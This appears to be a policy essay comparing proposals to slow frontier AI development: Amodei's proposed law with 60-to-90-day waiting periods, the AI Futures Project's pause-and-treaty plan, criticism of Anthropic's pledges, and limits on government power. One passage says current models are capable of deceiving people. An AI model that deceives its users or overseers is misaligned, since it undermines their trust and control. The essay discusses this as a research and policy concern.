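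Like the cigarette makers of 1969, Anthropic wants a law that would bind its competitors too, and is not promising restraint to avoid one. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and would let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. Such a law would punish breaches and avoid the antitrust problem.

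The AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day period, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are all medians and very uncertain. They suggest that Amodei's law would provide a useful delay, though one much shorter than the year or two he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

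### The case for pacing without a halt

Amodei argues that developers would have learned little about dangerous AI from extra time in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do those things, and researchers can learn from them. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

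A LessWrong commenter made a numerical argument against a company stopping alone. If things would go well about 80 percent of the time when a careful company leads, but only 60 percent when someone else does, the careful company makes the world less safe by dropping out. This reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and companies that all reason this way will all keep racing. Amodei knows this, so he wants the law to slow everyone.

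Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic encourages rivals to go faster as well as to adopt its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the safety gains justify the added speed. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks setting an example works best from the lead, but concedes that it works to some extent from behind. That concession strengthens Mowshowitz's point, because it implies that Anthropic could give up part of its lead and keep much of its influence.

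### The case for a pause and then a treaty

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's numbers leave too little time to make superintelligent AI safe, which it expects would take many years of slower development. If the American lead over China is less than a year, the United States cannot get those years by slowing down unilaterally. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

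This is a bargaining moratorium in Herzog and Parson's sense, and their record is mixed. Eisenhower's offer of a one-year pause led to negotiations with the other side in 1958, although the talks failed. When Gorbachev stopped testing unilaterally in 1985, the United States carried on. A rival that is behind may prefer to use the time to catch up. But a pause that requires a visible sacrifice is more convincing than a speech, and Gorbachev's led to seismologists working near the Soviet test site.

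The group also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. He would block models that cross a capability threshold unless safety has improved to match, while the group would cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, because current science cannot settle disputes about whether a particular model is safe enough. The cap has the better precedent, since monitors can measure the size of an explosion more easily than its purpose. Inspectors could likewise measure computing power more easily than a model's safety. But a cap would also restrict harmless research, and it would become less effective as companies learned to do more with the same computing power.

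Whether slowing only American companies would be enough depends on how long alignment will take, which nobody knows. It may be enough if Amodei is right that a year or two of careful work could make a great difference. But if the AI Futures Project is right, slowing down without China would use up the American lead and leave the main problem unsolved.

### The charge that the pledges are self-serving

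When Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic promoted the idea of a global pause in June 2026, critics called it cover for the company's upcoming stock market debut, according to The Executive Brief. The journalist Tae Kim accused Anthropic of spreading fear. The case against the November pledges is similar. They make a company that warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" look responsible. The pretraining delay may set it back only days, and the new rules it wants could burden smaller competitors more than they burden it.

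Some of Anthropic's actions do not fit this account well. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to move more than 100 of its technical staff off capability work. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to oppose a broad federal override of state laws, or to insist that complying with AI legislation should not shield it from lawsuits. The critics have a stronger case when they point out how little sacrifice the pledges have required so far.

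The pledges could still be useful if the motive were selfish. Distillers kept their advertising off television for decades to protect their own interests, and the public benefited for as long as doing so served those interests. The motive matters because it indicates when a company will stop keeping its pledge. If Anthropic slows down for the sake of its reputation, it will keep its promises only while customers, recruits and investors reward it for doing so and can tell whether it has.

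### Whether governments are losing the power to restrain AI

Every proposal beyond unilateral pledges needs governments, and some people think governments' power over AI is shrinking. Legislatures take years to pass a complicated law, while METR found that one company's pace had doubled in a year. Officials rely on developers to tell them what the models can do. As methods improve, a given capability needs less computing power, so more people can reach it without regulators seeing. Governments also have growing reasons not to interfere. On the day of the accord, Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

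The argument is strongest for capabilities that have already spread. No government can recall published weights, and a law that arrives two years late may regulate models that anyone can already build. The argument is weaker at the frontier, because training the most capable models still takes enormous numbers of chips in large data centres, which governments can find, inspect and cut off. In September the president got the leaders of six of the largest companies to sign a document together, and he could have asked them for much more. Washington has so far chosen not to use most of its power over frontier developers, but the longer it waits, the more capabilities will spread beyond its control.
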